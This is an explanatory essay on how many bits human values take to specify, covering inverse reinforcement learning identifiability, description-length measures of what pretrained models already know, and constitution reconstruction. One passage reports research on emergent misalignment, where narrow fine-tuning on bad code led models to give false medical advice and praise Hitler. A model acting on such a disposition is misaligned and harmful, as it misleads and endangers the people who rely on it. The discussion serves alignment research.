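*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* argues that values can be learned only if they are low-dimensional, meaning that few separate quantities drive behaviour. It proposes that evolution compressed human motivation into a few channels, which allowed tiny genetic changes to alter behaviour in specific ways. Compression loses information, so on this view inconsistency in human values is a sign of the compression that makes them learnable.

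The article shows how much this helps using a result from Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). In that paper, a system watches an expert, such as a driver, without being told the expert's reward function. The reward is a weighted sum of k known features, such as being in the right-hand lane or hitting another car, with unknown weights. The system estimates how much of each feature the expert's behaviour produces over time, then looks for a policy that produces about the same amounts. Two policies that match on every feature earn the same reward whatever the weights are.

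Abbeel and Ng prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the system's total reward will fall short of the expert's by no more than ε if the number of demonstrations m satisfies

m ≥ [2k / (ε(1 − γ))²] × ln(2k/δ).

A discount γ of 0.9 corresponds to looking about ten steps ahead, and 0.99 to about a hundred. The article sets ε to 0.1 and δ to 0.05, which gives these numbers of demonstrations:

| | 10 dimensions | 1,000 dimensions |
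|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| γ = 0.99 | 120 million | 21 billion |

According to the article, "we are doomed" if learning complex values takes at least 20 billion demonstrations, but having only ten dimensions would reduce that number by a factor of about 200.

Abbeel and Ng prove that this many demonstrations is enough, but not that fewer would fail, so the formula can't support the first conclusion. Far fewer were enough in their own tests. On a grid with 64 features and γ = 0.99, the system came close to the expert's performance after only a few demonstrations, while the formula gives about a billion at the article's settings. In a driving simulator, the system learned to imitate each of five driving styles from two minutes of demonstration, including one that aimed to hit as many cars as possible.

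The article also describes ε = 0.1 as a 10% tolerance, but it is much stricter. In the theorem, the reward can be as high as 1 at every step, so the total can reach 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 for the shorter horizon and 100 for the longer one. An error of 0.1 is therefore 1% or 0.1% of the maximum. For a tolerance of 10% of the maximum, the formula gives about 12,000 demonstrations for ten dimensions and 2.1 million for a thousand, with either horizon. The figure of 21 billion is 10,000 times the number that would be enough for that tolerance.

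Having fewer dimensions seems to reduce the number of demonstrations needed. Abbeel and Ng's system needed fewer when they told it in advance which features carried any reward. But their theorem assumes that someone has already listed the features, and making that list may be most of the work of learning human values. The theorem also guarantees only that the system will perform about as well as the expert. The system may never recover the expert's reward function, so the number of demonstrations doesn't measure the information in that function.

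The article expresses confidence in the direction of its argument but not in its numbers, and suggests a more direct test. People would compare pairs of options that involve their values, and researchers would track how well earlier answers predicted later ones. If values have about ten dimensions, the predictions should stop improving much after roughly 150 comparisons. This test would use evidence from people, whereas the formula only shows what follows from an assumed number of dimensions.

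The article also cites two studies that use principal component analysis or a similar method, which finds the directions along which data varies most. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* breaks down human preferences between language-model responses into 2,048 directions, ranked by how much variation each explains. Among the first 100, most of the directions that performed well came before number 40. In *Alignment is Localized*, four components that accounted for about 15% of the variance reproduced nearly all the effect of training a model on preferences.

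These results are weaker evidence about people than they first appear. The 15% seems to be a share of the variation in a language model's internal activity, not in people's preferences. Both studies also count directions inside a model that has already learned a great deal, so finding a single direction for goodness doesn't mean that goodness can be described briefly.

One reader also questioned whether a narrow genetic channel implies simple values. A learner with a simple reward rule can still acquire complicated values from complicated training data, which a human lifetime supplies. The genome limits the complexity of the reward rule, but learned values only have to fit in the brain, which Byrnes says has billions or trillions of adjustable parameters. The reader added that any effective learning algorithm must be biased toward simple solutions, so values might be somewhat simple even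 without the narrow genetic channel.

### What it means to be ten bits short

Nobody expects to specify human values exactly, so it matters how bad a shortfall of a given number of bits would be. In an online exchange in 2010, one participant suggested that a short description could approximate human values. Another replied that an approximation should come within about ten bits of the right answer, and that the proposal was perhaps 500 bits away. The first participant thought this meant a message ten bits long, and objected that ten bits was hardly a message. The second had meant a description about ten bits short of full accuracy, such as one that supplied 100 bits when 110 were needed.

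A description that is ten bits short leaves 1,024 equally likely candidates, and one that is 500 bits short leaves about 3 × 10¹⁵⁰. The percentage of bits specified can therefore be misleading. If the generators took a million bits to describe, a description that was 99.99% complete would still be 100 bits short and would leave about 10³⁰ candidates. How serious that is depends on how many of those candidates would lead a system to behave acceptably.

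The two participants also disagreed about the environment. The first argued that a machine would live in the same world as people, so its designers wouldn't have to describe that world, only specify where and when to look. The second answered that a shared environment makes it possible to describe another person's values with little information once the machine has one person's, but doesn't help with the first person's. Wentworth's distinction explains why both had a point. Telling a system where to find people takes few bits, but the system still needs the generators, or something that does the same job, to work out values from what it observes there.

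## How much of that information a trained language model already holds

Yudkowsky's argument concerned an AI that could learn nothing more about humans. But developers first *pretrain* a language model to predict terabytes of text, much of it about what people want, praise, regret and forbid. If the model absorbs information about human values from this text, people only have to supply the K(values | model) bits still missing.

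A trained language model certainly has room for this information. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2025) used controlled datasets of facts, such as the capital of the USA, to estimate that language models store about two bits of knowledge per parameter (one of the numbers that training adjusts). At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, more than twice as many as the human genome contains. But this is a capacity for facts, and it doesn't show how much information about values a model actually holds.

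### Conditional task complexity

In 2023 Zhou and colleagues proposed the *superficial alignment hypothesis*, which holds that a model learns nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use with people. They had trained a pretrained model to follow instructions well with only 1,000 examples. Critics replied that performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more *fine-tuning*, which is further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset.

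Vergara-Browne and colleagues think that the two sides talked past each other because nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities", so they restated the hypothesis in terms of program length. A task T, in their definition, consists of the possible inputs, the possible outputs, a probability for each input and a function that scores each answer. If θ stands for a model's weights and δ for the average score to reach, then

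C(T at δ) = min { length(P) : program P scores at least δ on T }

C(T at δ | θ) = min { length(P) : program P, with access to θ, scores at least δ on T }

I(T at δ; θ) = C(T at δ) − C(T at δ | θ).

The information a model holds about a task is the length of the shortest standalone program for the task minus the length of the shortest program that can use the model. If the first were a billion bits and the second 4,000 (both invented figures), the model would hold 999,996,000 bits about the task. Nobody has measured this for a real task, because that would require finding the shortest program that solves the task without any pretrained model. Experiments can investigate only the second length, which is the information the model still lacks.

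Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for three kinds of short program. The first contains compressed training examples and fine-tunes the model on them when it runs. The second contains a small set of extra weights to attach to the model. The third contains a compressed prompt and leaves the weights unchanged. The model itself compresses the text, so passages it predicts well take few bits. They tested the open models SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and Olmo3, in versions with 7 billion and 32 billion.

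Without help, the pretrained models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or 545 bytes, raised the largest model's score to 72.2%. Another, of 3,992 bits, raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo3's score on a standard measure of English-to-French translation from 22.6 to 34.4. The mathematics gains depended on pretraining. With an untrained copy of Olmo3, the best program solved only 1.1% of the problems, compared with 67.6% with the pretrained model.

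Higher scores require much longer programs. With about 1.2 million bits, some 275 times as many, the largest model reached 78.4% in mathematics, and even the longest programs did not improve on that by much. In instruction following, the pretrained models needed slightly more than 10 million bits to reach their best scores. In a separate comparison, the figure for the smaller Olmo3 was 25 million. The number of missing bits therefore depends heavily on the target performance, and a pretrained model can need a few thousand bits to perform decently but millions to perform at its best.

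Developers usually follow pretraining with *post-training*, which turns a predictor of text into an assistant. Before post-training, SmolLM3's mathematics score kept improving until programs reached about 50 billion bits. Afterward, programs longer than about 10,000 bits added little in mathematics or instruction following for either SmolLM3 or the smaller Olmo3. Post-training also raised SmolLM3's best mathematics score from 58.4% to 82.8%. It had already put the other necessary bits into the weights, and Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that the post-training data included training examples for both tests. Any estimate of how many bits about values a finished assistant lacks would likewise leave out whatever its developers had already added.

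All these figures are upper limits, as measured description lengths always are. They also leave out the effort of finding the program. Finding those 545 bytes took a search through many settings and a large training set, and a person who wanted to send the model the right 545 bytes about values would first have to know which bytes to send.

A model can also follow instructions without having good values. The test uses instructions that a computer can check, such as a minimum number of words, and a model could obey all of them while helping with a fraud. To measure the complexity of good conduct in the same way, researchers would need a function that scores answers by how good they are, but value learning is the attempt to find that function.

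### Eliciting an ability and teaching one

Conditional complexity measures the length of the shortest program that would work. A related measure counts the bits a model learns from a particular set of examples. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) explains this measure with a sender and a receiver who have identical copies of a model and have agreed on a training procedure. Both have the questions, but only the sender has the answers.

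The sender encodes the first answer using the model's own probabilities, so that an answer with probability p costs −log₂ p bits. The receiver decodes it, both train their copies on it, and they move on to the second question with the updated model. By the end they have the same trained model, although the sender never transmitted a weight. The total cost includes a good deal that is of no further use, such as accidents of wording. To remove it, Donoway and colleagues subtract what the final model would need to encode the same number of new answers. With n examples and an average cost of L bits for a new answer after training,

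excess description length = Σ −log₂ p(answer i, before training on it) − nL.

Suppose three models each receive 100 answers to yes/no questions, and all three start out guessing, with a loss of one bit per answer. After one answer, the first has learned what the questioner wants, and it then gives the right answer a probability of 93%, for a loss of 0.1 bits per answer. The second needs 50 answers to get that far, and the third receives coin flips as answers, so it can't do better than guessing.

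| | Cost of the 100 answers | Cost of 100 new ones | Excess description length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learns from one answer | 10.9 bits | 10 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Learns after 50 answers | 55 bits | 10 bits | 45 bits |
| Coin flips | 100 bits | 100 bits | 0 bits |

The first two models look the same on tests both before and after training, but their excess description lengths differ by a factor of 50. Donoway and colleagues say fine-tuning *elicits* an ability when the model already has it and few bits bring it out, and *teaches* an ability when the model has to absorb new structure. The coin flips are a useful check for data about people, because a rater who clicks at random also produces many bits but nothing for a model to learn.

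Elicitation and teaching should also look different as the dataset grows. Each further example adds less than the one before in elicitation, whereas the information absorbed per example can rise at first in teaching. Donoway and colleagues explain the rise with the coupon collector's problem, in which someone draws coupons at random until the set is complete. If a task has ten equally common parts and a model has to see an example of each, it will need about 29 random examples on average, and with 100 parts it will need about 519. If human values are a long list of separate items, as some accounts of the brain's inborn rules suggest, then teaching them to a model that had none would be a task of this kind.

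Donoway and colleagues preview experiments on models from the Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and TinyStories families, with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The predicted patterns appeared in arithmetic and reasoning tasks, and shuffling the labels brought the measure close to zero. Teaching a model a relevant skill beforehand, such as multiplication written with the usual symbols, turned a teaching task into an elicitation task and cut the information required by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. *Bits That Count* also applies the measure to reading comprehension, science questions and instruction following. It reports that in many cases a few bits in a single example are enough for a model to reach a large share of its best performance.

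*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* counts adjusted parameters instead. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half the gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95% of it. If each parameter takes 16 bits, 100 of them hold at most 1,600 bits. This is the same order of magnitude as the length of the short programs for mathematics and translation, although the two methods are quite different.

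None of these experiments measured values. Excess description length so far covers only training on correct answers, and Donoway and colleagues say that extending it to training on preferences, the usual way of shaping an assistant's behavior, needs further theory. The measure is also an average over typical inputs. A rule that applies to one input in 10,000 and saves one bit each time adds only 0.0001 bits per example. A rule for what a model should do in a rare catastrophe would therefore barely affect the measure, even if a great deal depended on it.

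### How much one example can tell

Donoway and colleagues argue that one example can be enough because a single answer can eliminate many hypotheses at once. Suppose a learner considers 1,024 rules equally likely, and only one of them predicts "yes" to a certain question. If the answer is "yes", the learner's uncertainty falls by ten bits, even though a yes/no answer carries at most one bit on average.

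But the learner gave that answer a probability of one in 1,024. The answer will nearly always be "no", which rules out a single candidate, so the expected gain from the question is only about 0.011 bits. The mutual information between a label and the rule behind it can never exceed the label's entropy, so Donoway and colleagues go too far when they write that it can be large even when that entropy is small. Elsewhere in the paper, they do state that one example adds at most the logarithm of the number of possible labels to the excess description length.

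A better explanation of why single examples work so well is that the model is missing few bits. A pretrained model might continue "What is 2 + 2?" with "4", with "2 × 2" or with a remark that this is a simple addition problem, since all three kinds of reply appear in existing text. If the three are equally likely, an example that shows which kind the user wants supplies about 1.6 bits, and the model can already add. Fine-tuning examples are also usually whole passages rather than yes/no labels, so they aren't limited to one bit each and can carry hundreds.

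### Small changes that select a disposition

Something similar seems to happen with conduct. In *emergent misalignment*, fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour changes how it acts on unrelated subjects. One participant in the discussion of *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck* describes a "general evil" in such models that includes writing bad code, giving false medical advice and supporting Hitler. Examples of bad code contain no information about medicine or Hitler, so the fine-tuning must have selected a disposition that pretraining had already made available. Selecting one of 16 equally likely dispositions would take four bits.

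The same participant hopes for an "emergent alignment", in which training a model to be good in many respects makes it good in others too. This might take only a few bits, if a few are enough to select a bad disposition. The evidence only partly supports this, because it shows that a model has connected many kinds of bad conduct with one another, but what the model has learned as their opposite might be ordinary politeness rather than anything people would want a powerful system to act on. A good disposition that takes few bits to select would also be easy to replace with a worse one.

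A single direction inside the model, or a few, often controls the shift. A direction is a pattern in the model's internal activity that can be stronger or weaker. The participant took this as evidence that human values are low-dimensional, since such a small part of the model seemed to contain its understanding of morality.

Another reader objected that the direction only indicates where the model's current internal state falls on a scale the model had already learned, and doesn't describe goodness itself. Models probably have one direction for "elephant" too, but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it a single 16-bit number. The direction refers to a long description stored in the model's weights.

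The two lengths are easy to tell apart in the notation used for the genome. If c is again a small constant,

K(goodness) ≤ K(model) + K(goodness | model) + c.

The second term is the pointer. If it is a single direction in a model whose internal state consists of 4,096 16-bit numbers, writing it out takes 65,536 bits, or 8 kilobytes. The first term can take gigabytes. The participant accepted the objection and suggested the model's size as an upper limit on the length of the description. A model with 8 billion one-byte parameters stores some decent approximation of goodness in 8 gigabytes, along with everything else it has learned, but it is unknown how much of that storage concerns goodness.

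If a model represents wellbeing along a single direction, people who have the model need to supply only enough information to identify that direction. *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in LLM Embeddings* (2023) describes experiments that require little more than this. They take the numbers a language model uses to represent a text, reduce them to a few dimensions by principal component analysis, and fit a simple classifier to examples about wellbeing. When one dimension is left, the classifier just has to learn which end is good, so people supply about one bit of information beyond what the model already holds.

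A slightly wrong pointer to human values in a model can also pick out a different concept. The model may represent what people call good, what raters approve of and what is good for people close together, and the three agree on most ordinary examples. Even a perfect pointer would show only that the model represents human values, and a system can represent values without acting on them.

### Representing the world as people do

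If the model already holds the description, feedback should teach it more when that description matches the human one. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2024) gives the example of a robot assistant that steals some candy and gets a mild penalty. A robot that groups actions as its owner does will infer that it should also avoid worse kinds of harm. One that groups them differently may have to commit each kind of harm to learn that it is bad.

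An earlier version of the study, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), tested this on an artificial problem. Each of 50 actions had a random morality score between −3 and 3. A learner repeatedly chose among ten of them and received a noisy reward based on the score. It also had a table of how similar each pair of actions was, calculated as 6 minus the difference between their scores. Across more than 2,300 runs, the experimenters replaced anywhere from none to all of the scores used to build the table with random ones. The more scores they replaced, the less accurate the table became.

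Learners with more accurate tables took fewer immoral actions before mastering the problem. The rank correlation was between −0.70 and −0.80 for three kinds of learner. Learners with accurate tables also learned faster. Below a certain accuracy, learners that used the table did worse than one that ignored similarity.

The artificial problem shows the mechanism clearly, partly because it is so favourable. An accurate table gives the distance between every pair of scores, so it fixes all 50 scores except for a shift up or down and a reversal of good and bad. Two exact ratings of actions with different scores would determine both the shift and the direction. The learner's representation contained nearly all the information about the "values", and the learner needed the rewards only to work out how to read it.

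Because real similarity judgments are not built from the answers, Wynn and colleagues also collected people's ratings of short descriptions of actions, and similarity judgments from both people and several language models. The later version covers ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness. Learners again took fewer harmful actions, and handled new ones better, when their similarity judgments were closer to people's. Wynn and colleagues also show, in a simplified mathematical model, that mistakes about how new actions resemble familiar ones do more damage than mistakes about how familiar actions resemble one another. They consider human-like representations helpful for learning values but not sufficient.

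### Writing the missing bits down as principles

People could also supply the missing information in words. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) takes a dataset of choices between pairs of responses and looks for a short list of written principles, a "constitution", that lets a language model reconstruct as many of those choices as possible. In effect, this is a search for a short program in English that the language model runs.

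*Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such lists work on three collections of human preferences, using six language models and up to 30 principles per list. A language model that read the list and then judged new pairs agreed with the recorded choice 64.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A refined procedure, which discards weak principles early and rewrites doubtful ones using counterexamples, raised agreement to 65.5%.

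A choice between two equally likely responses contains one bit, and a prediction that is right 65.5% of the time supplies only about 0.07 of it. Some of the remainder is probably noise that no list could predict, since people disagree with one another and sometimes with themselves, but some may be real preferences that do not fit into 30 sentences.

Even the 0.07 bits come partly from the model that applies the principles. A list may include principles favouring both correctness and brevity but no rule for when they conflict, so the model has to decide which matters more. Clifford and colleagues compared the judging model with a simple majority vote on the same principles, in which each principle counts once for the response it favours. The two methods chose the same response 73.4% of the time, and 78.4% after refinement. When two different language models agreed that a principle applied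 to a pair, they agreed on which response it favoured about 72% of the time, compared with 80.5% for one model asked repeatedly.

A written principle therefore also relies on information the model already holds, so its meaning depends on which model reads it. "Be considerate" takes few bits to send because the model is supposed to hold information about what considerate people do. Clifford and colleagues suspect that a judging model fills the gaps in a vague list with its own preferences, which can improve the score while making the list a worse explanation of the data. Which information about human values is missing thus always depends on the model, and a list that is complete enough for one model may lead another to a different conclusion about what people want.

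Clifford and colleagues also found that different procedures can produce lists that differ substantially in content but reconstruct the recorded choices about equally well. More text from the model doesn't show which list gives people's actual reasons, and the choices themselves may not either.

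## What human behaviour cannot reveal about human values

People can make the same choices for different reasons, and watching more choices does not always reveal the real reasons. Researchers study this problem in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which infers from behaviour a reward function that would explain it. Much of the theory concerns *identifiability*, which is whether unlimited evidence of a given kind would single out one objective.

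### Many objectives behind the same behaviour

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell worked out in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) which reward functions make a given policy the best one. Suppose R lists the reward for each state, P_π holds the probabilities of moving between states under the observed policy, and P_a holds the probabilities under some action a. The policy is optimal if and only if, for every a,

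(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The inverse matrix adds up discounted future rewards. The condition means an agent could never gain by taking action a once and then returning to the policy.

A whole region of reward functions satisfies these inequalities, and it always includes a reward of zero everywhere, because an agent that cares about nothing has no reason to prefer any policy to the observed one. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no series of experiments can rule out the zero reward. They also describe an agent in a maze that always takes a shortest route to a square x. It may be that only x is rewarding, or that another square, y, gives a smaller reward and the agent passes through it whenever a shortest route allows. In that maze, both explanations predict the same steps from every starting point.

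Behaviour can supply only limited information about values when different objectives predict the same behaviour. Suppose 1,024 equally likely objectives fall into 64 groups of 16, and all the objectives in a group predict exactly the same behaviour. Identifying the objective takes ten bits, but even unlimited observation gives at most six, which is enough to identify the group. Observation cannot supply the other four because every observation is equally probable under all 16 objectives in a group, so their relative probabilities never change from the prior.

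Potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each step, is one source of such groups. Suppose a woman can spend the day in the park for a reward of 5, or go to the station for no reward and then on to the beach for a reward of 10. Her discount factor γ is 0.9. Setting Φ to 10 at the station and 0 everywhere else turns the first objective in the table into the second.

| Step | First objective | Second objective |
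|---|---|---|
| Home to park | 5 | 5 |
| Home to station | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Station to beach | 10 | 10 + 0.9 × 0 − 10 = 0 |
| Whole trip to the beach | 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 | 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9 |

Under the first objective she wants to be at the beach, and under the second she loves arriving at the station and gets nothing more from the beach. She goes to the beach under both, so observing a thousand more trips would not show which objective she has.

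The difference matters if the trains stop running and a trip to the station ends there. Nobody has ever seen her day end at the station, so her behaviour doesn't constrain the reward for that step. A system that scores it at zero would send her to the park under the first objective and to a station with no trains under the second.

### What each kind of evidence leaves open

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how large these groups are for several kinds of evidence, assuming unlimited data and a fixed environment with finitely many states and actions. A "noisily rational" person in the table is more likely, but not certain, to choose better options, following a rule like the exponential one that Jeon and colleagues use.

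| Unlimited evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Actions of a perfectly rational person | Any change that leaves the same actions best |
| Actions of a noisily rational person | Potential shaping, and shifting reward among an action's possible results without changing the average |
| Noisy comparisons of complete histories | Shaping that adds the same amount to every history, and the rewards of steps that can never be reached |
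| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Only the rewards of impossible steps |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | The scale of the rewards, sometimes more, and the rewards of impossible steps |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones. If β is 1, a person who picks the better of two histories 73% of the time rates it one point higher, and a person who picks it 88% of the time rates it two points higher. Someone who never errs picks the better one every time, whether the gap is one point or a hundred. But inferring the gap from the error rate requires knowing exactly how people err, and Skalse and colleagues warn that the result depends heavily on that assumption.

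Ambiguity does no harm if all the remaining objectives lead to the same decision. Skalse and colleagues state this as a condition. If f(R) is the evidence that a reward R would produce and g(R) is the result someone wants to compute from it, the evidence is sufficient when

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂).

Most of the sources studied meet this condition when the goal is to find a best policy in the environment the data came from. Error-free comparisons do not, because they give only a ranking. They can show that the woman prefers the beach to the park and the park to staying at home, but not whether she would give up a guaranteed day in the park for a 50% chance of the beach.

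Using a learned reward in a new environment is much riskier. Suppose half the trains go to the beach and half to the mountains, and passengers cannot tell which is which. We can learn from a passenger's behaviour that her average reward for boarding is 5, but not whether the beach is worth 10 and the mountains 0, or the other way round. If the timetable changes so that nine trains in ten go to the beach, boarding is worth 9 in the first case and 1 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the probabilities of an action's results have changed, a learned reward that fits the old evidence perfectly can give that action any average reward. The proof requires rewards that depend on an action's result, and this particular ambiguity disappears if they depend only on the state and the action.

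Some researchers deal with the ambiguity by convention. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects one representative from the rewards that fit the behaviour and proves how accurately a finite amount of data can recover it. Selecting one makes the problem well defined, but the guarantee does not cover how far that reward is from the person's actual reward.

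### Watching the same person in different circumstances

Amin and Singh distinguish two kinds of ambiguity. One is only a choice of units, since rescaling every reward or adding the same amount to each never changes behaviour. The other comes from the experiment, and a better experiment can remove it. In the maze, moving the walls so that y no longer lies on a shortest route to x shows whether the agent will go out of its way for y.

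An experimenter who can set up any environment can recover the whole reward function in this way, apart from its units. Amin and Singh's method first finds the best and worst states by making the agent choose between pairs, as in a knockout tournament. For each remaining state, it then offers the agent a choice between that state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is almost indifferent. With d states and a tolerated error of ε, the number of experiments grows only as log(d/ε).

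The agent must behave optimally in every environment, and its reward must not be the same everywhere. The experimenter must also have complete control over what each action leads to, which Amin and Singh call unrealistic. They tested mazes of 100 squares, in which the experimenter could only place walls. One square was worth 10 points, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best method that used a single maze misjudged some square by more than 5 points.

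Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, explain by counting why one environment is not enough. With n states and k actions, a reward function has n × k numbers. A policy gives a probability for each action, but the probabilities in each state sum to one, so it reveals only n × (k − 1) numbers. With 100 states and four actions, that is 300 out of 400. The other 100 say how good it is to be in each state, counting everything that will follow. They can take any values v(s), and for each choice of v exactly one reward function produces the observed policy π:

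f(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′).

T gives the probabilities of the next state, and λ is how much the person randomises.

Cao and colleagues prove that the policies of two agents with the same reward usually determine that reward up to a constant if the agents have different discounts or live in environments with different transition probabilities. In the beach example, watching the woman when she is more impatient would be enough to tell the two objectives apart. With a discount of 0.4, the trip is worth 4 on the first objective, so she goes to the park, but it is still worth 9 on the second, so she goes to the station.

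The theorem requires the two situations to differ enough for a set of equations to have essentially one solution. It also assumes that the observer knows both discounts, both sets of transition probabilities and λ, and that both agents randomise optimally for their λ. These assumptions are reasonable for a simulated agent, but an observer of a person would have to find out the discount and the pattern of errors, among other things.

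### Planners and rewards

Observing people in more environments no longer solves the problem once they can make mistakes of an unknown kind. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair consisting of a *reward* R, which is what the person wants, and a *planner* p, which turns those wants into behaviour and includes every bias and oversight. Together they produce the person's policy, p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann suppose that an observer already knows the whole policy, so there is no behaviour left to observe, and the observer has to work out which pair produced the policy.

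Consider a shopper who always takes apples rather than bananas. At least three pairs explain this.

| Planner | Score for apples | Score for bananas | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the highest-scoring option | 1 | 0 | Apples |
| Anti-rational: takes the lowest-scoring option | −1 | 0 | Apples |
| Copier: takes apples whatever the scores | 0 | 0 | Apples |

The same can be done for any policy. Reversing both the planner and the reward always leaves behaviour unchanged, and a planner that ignores its reward is compatible with every reward. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that, without assumptions about the planner, behaviour does not constrain the reward at all. Whatever policy a system then follows, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward that fits the evidence.

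The result can also be stated in bits. Suppose a learner considers only two planners, rational and anti-rational, and two rewards, "apples are better" and "bananas are better", with all four combinations equally likely. When the shopper takes apples, two combinations remain. The learner has gained one bit of information about the planner-reward pair but none about the reward, which is still 50:50. If it had started out 99% sure that she was rational, it would have gained 0.92 bits about the reward from the same act. How much a learner can infer about values from an act depends on what it already assumes about the person.

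Christiano posed a similar task in 2015 and called it the easy goal inference problem. A system with unlimited computing power knows what a person would do in any situation and has to find a reasonable approximation of what the person wants. He argued that even this is hard. To do better than the person, the system must know which parts of the behaviour are mistakes, and people's mistakes are not just random noise around the right choice.

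### Why simplicity does not pick out the right pair

Scientists often choose among theories that fit the data equally well by taking the simplest, and one might hope that the absurd pairs are also the complicated ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they are among the simplest. They measure simplicity by description length. Any pair that fits can generate the policy with one extra instruction, to run the planner on the reward, and the policy can be turned into the copier pair with another short instruction. If c₁ and c₂ are small constants,

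K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + c₁

K(copier, 0) ≤ K(π) + c₂.

So the copier pair is never more than c₁ + c₂ bits longer than the simplest pair that fits. The same is true of a pair that gives the person a reward of 1 for whatever they do, which would mean they wanted every blunder they made. Reversing a pair also adds almost no length, since an instruction to take the lowest score is about as short as one to take the highest. We therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from its opposite by preferring short descriptions.

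Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that the reasonable pair is considerably longer than these, because it has to specify how large each bias is and where it applies. In one experiment, for example, irrelevant numbers influenced what people would pay for goods, and the effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. American and Indian participants in one study explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and some people change their minds about which choice is rational after hearing an argument. A reasonable pair would have to settle all these questions, and the policy alone does not determine the answers.

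The right pair of planner and reward could be the shortest in a programming language designed to make it so, but designing that language would require knowing the right pair. Counting running time as well as length does not help, because the copier runs as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude the absurd pairs described so far, but not mixtures that use one of those pairs in half of all situations and another in the rest.

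### What can be added to behaviour

People routinely work out what others want, and they often agree about it. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and call these *normative assumptions*. One might be that people seldom do the exact opposite of what they want. Such assumptions need not contain much information, since choosing between a reward function R and its negative, −R, takes a single bit. But no behaviour can show that such an assumption is wrong, so whoever chooses the assumption has to get it right by other means.

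Another source of information is what happens inside a person's head. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which only an unlikely four of a kind would beat, but Bob is betting very confidently, and she calls. She may want his money and have concluded from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites in that situation, yet both lead her to call. Someone who could read the procedure she followed would see whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner, and whether her rule was to call when her chance of winning was above one half or below it.

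This works only if the observer knows which of Alice's internal states represent the cards and which represent Bob, which is hard to work out. Asking her is much easier, but her answer is also behaviour. It is evidence about what she wants only if we assume that she knows what she wants and is telling the truth.

Researchers can also study the mistakes people make when their goal is already known. If an experimenter pays volunteers to reach a certain square of a maze, the experimenter can learn how they plan from the detours they take, and use that to interpret the behaviour of people whose goals are unknown. Shah and colleagues (2019) proposed learning a model of how people plan from data in this way. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) infers the reward directly from examples of flawed behaviour, without assuming a particular model of planning. Both approaches assume that people err in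 the same ways when they pursue their own goals as when they pursue an experimenter's. This assumption is plausible for slips in a maze, but much less so for choosing a career.

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, doubt that a system can learn biases accurately without some limit on the possible kinds of error. They suggest assuming that people make good use of limited time and mental effort, an assumption known as resource rationality. This would explain many biases as sensible shortcuts, and it excludes the anti-rational planner. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered a similar idea, that biases were efficient in the environments where humans evolved. They objected that it seems extremely difficult to apply and that it treats human goals as roughly the same as evolution's.

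### Growing certain of the wrong objective

Most methods assume a planner, usually a noisily rational one. If that assumption is wrong, more data can make the learner more certain but less accurate.

Suppose a shopper prefers apples, but the shop keeps them on the bottom shelf, so she takes the bananas at eye level seven times in ten. A learner models her as taking the fruit she prefers eight times in ten, wherever it is shelved. It starts with even odds on which fruit she prefers. Each time she takes bananas, the odds that she prefers them are multiplied by four, and each time she takes apples, they are divided by four. After ten visits, with seven bananas and three apples, the odds are 256 to 1 in favour of bananas. The learner's entropy has fallen from 1 bit to about 0.04, and the probability it assigns to apples, her true preference, has fallen from 50% to 0.4%. Another ten visits like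 these would bring the odds to 65,536 to 1.

The posterior generally concentrates on the candidate objectives whose predictions come closest to the observed behaviour. If the assumed planner is wrong, the true objective may not be among them. According to *Supervised Reward Inference*, Skalse and Abate showed in 2022 that assuming an incorrect model of behaviour almost always leads to an incorrect reward. The paper also cites a 2023 result that, in tasks with continuous actions such as steering, arbitrarily small errors in the model can cause almost arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward.

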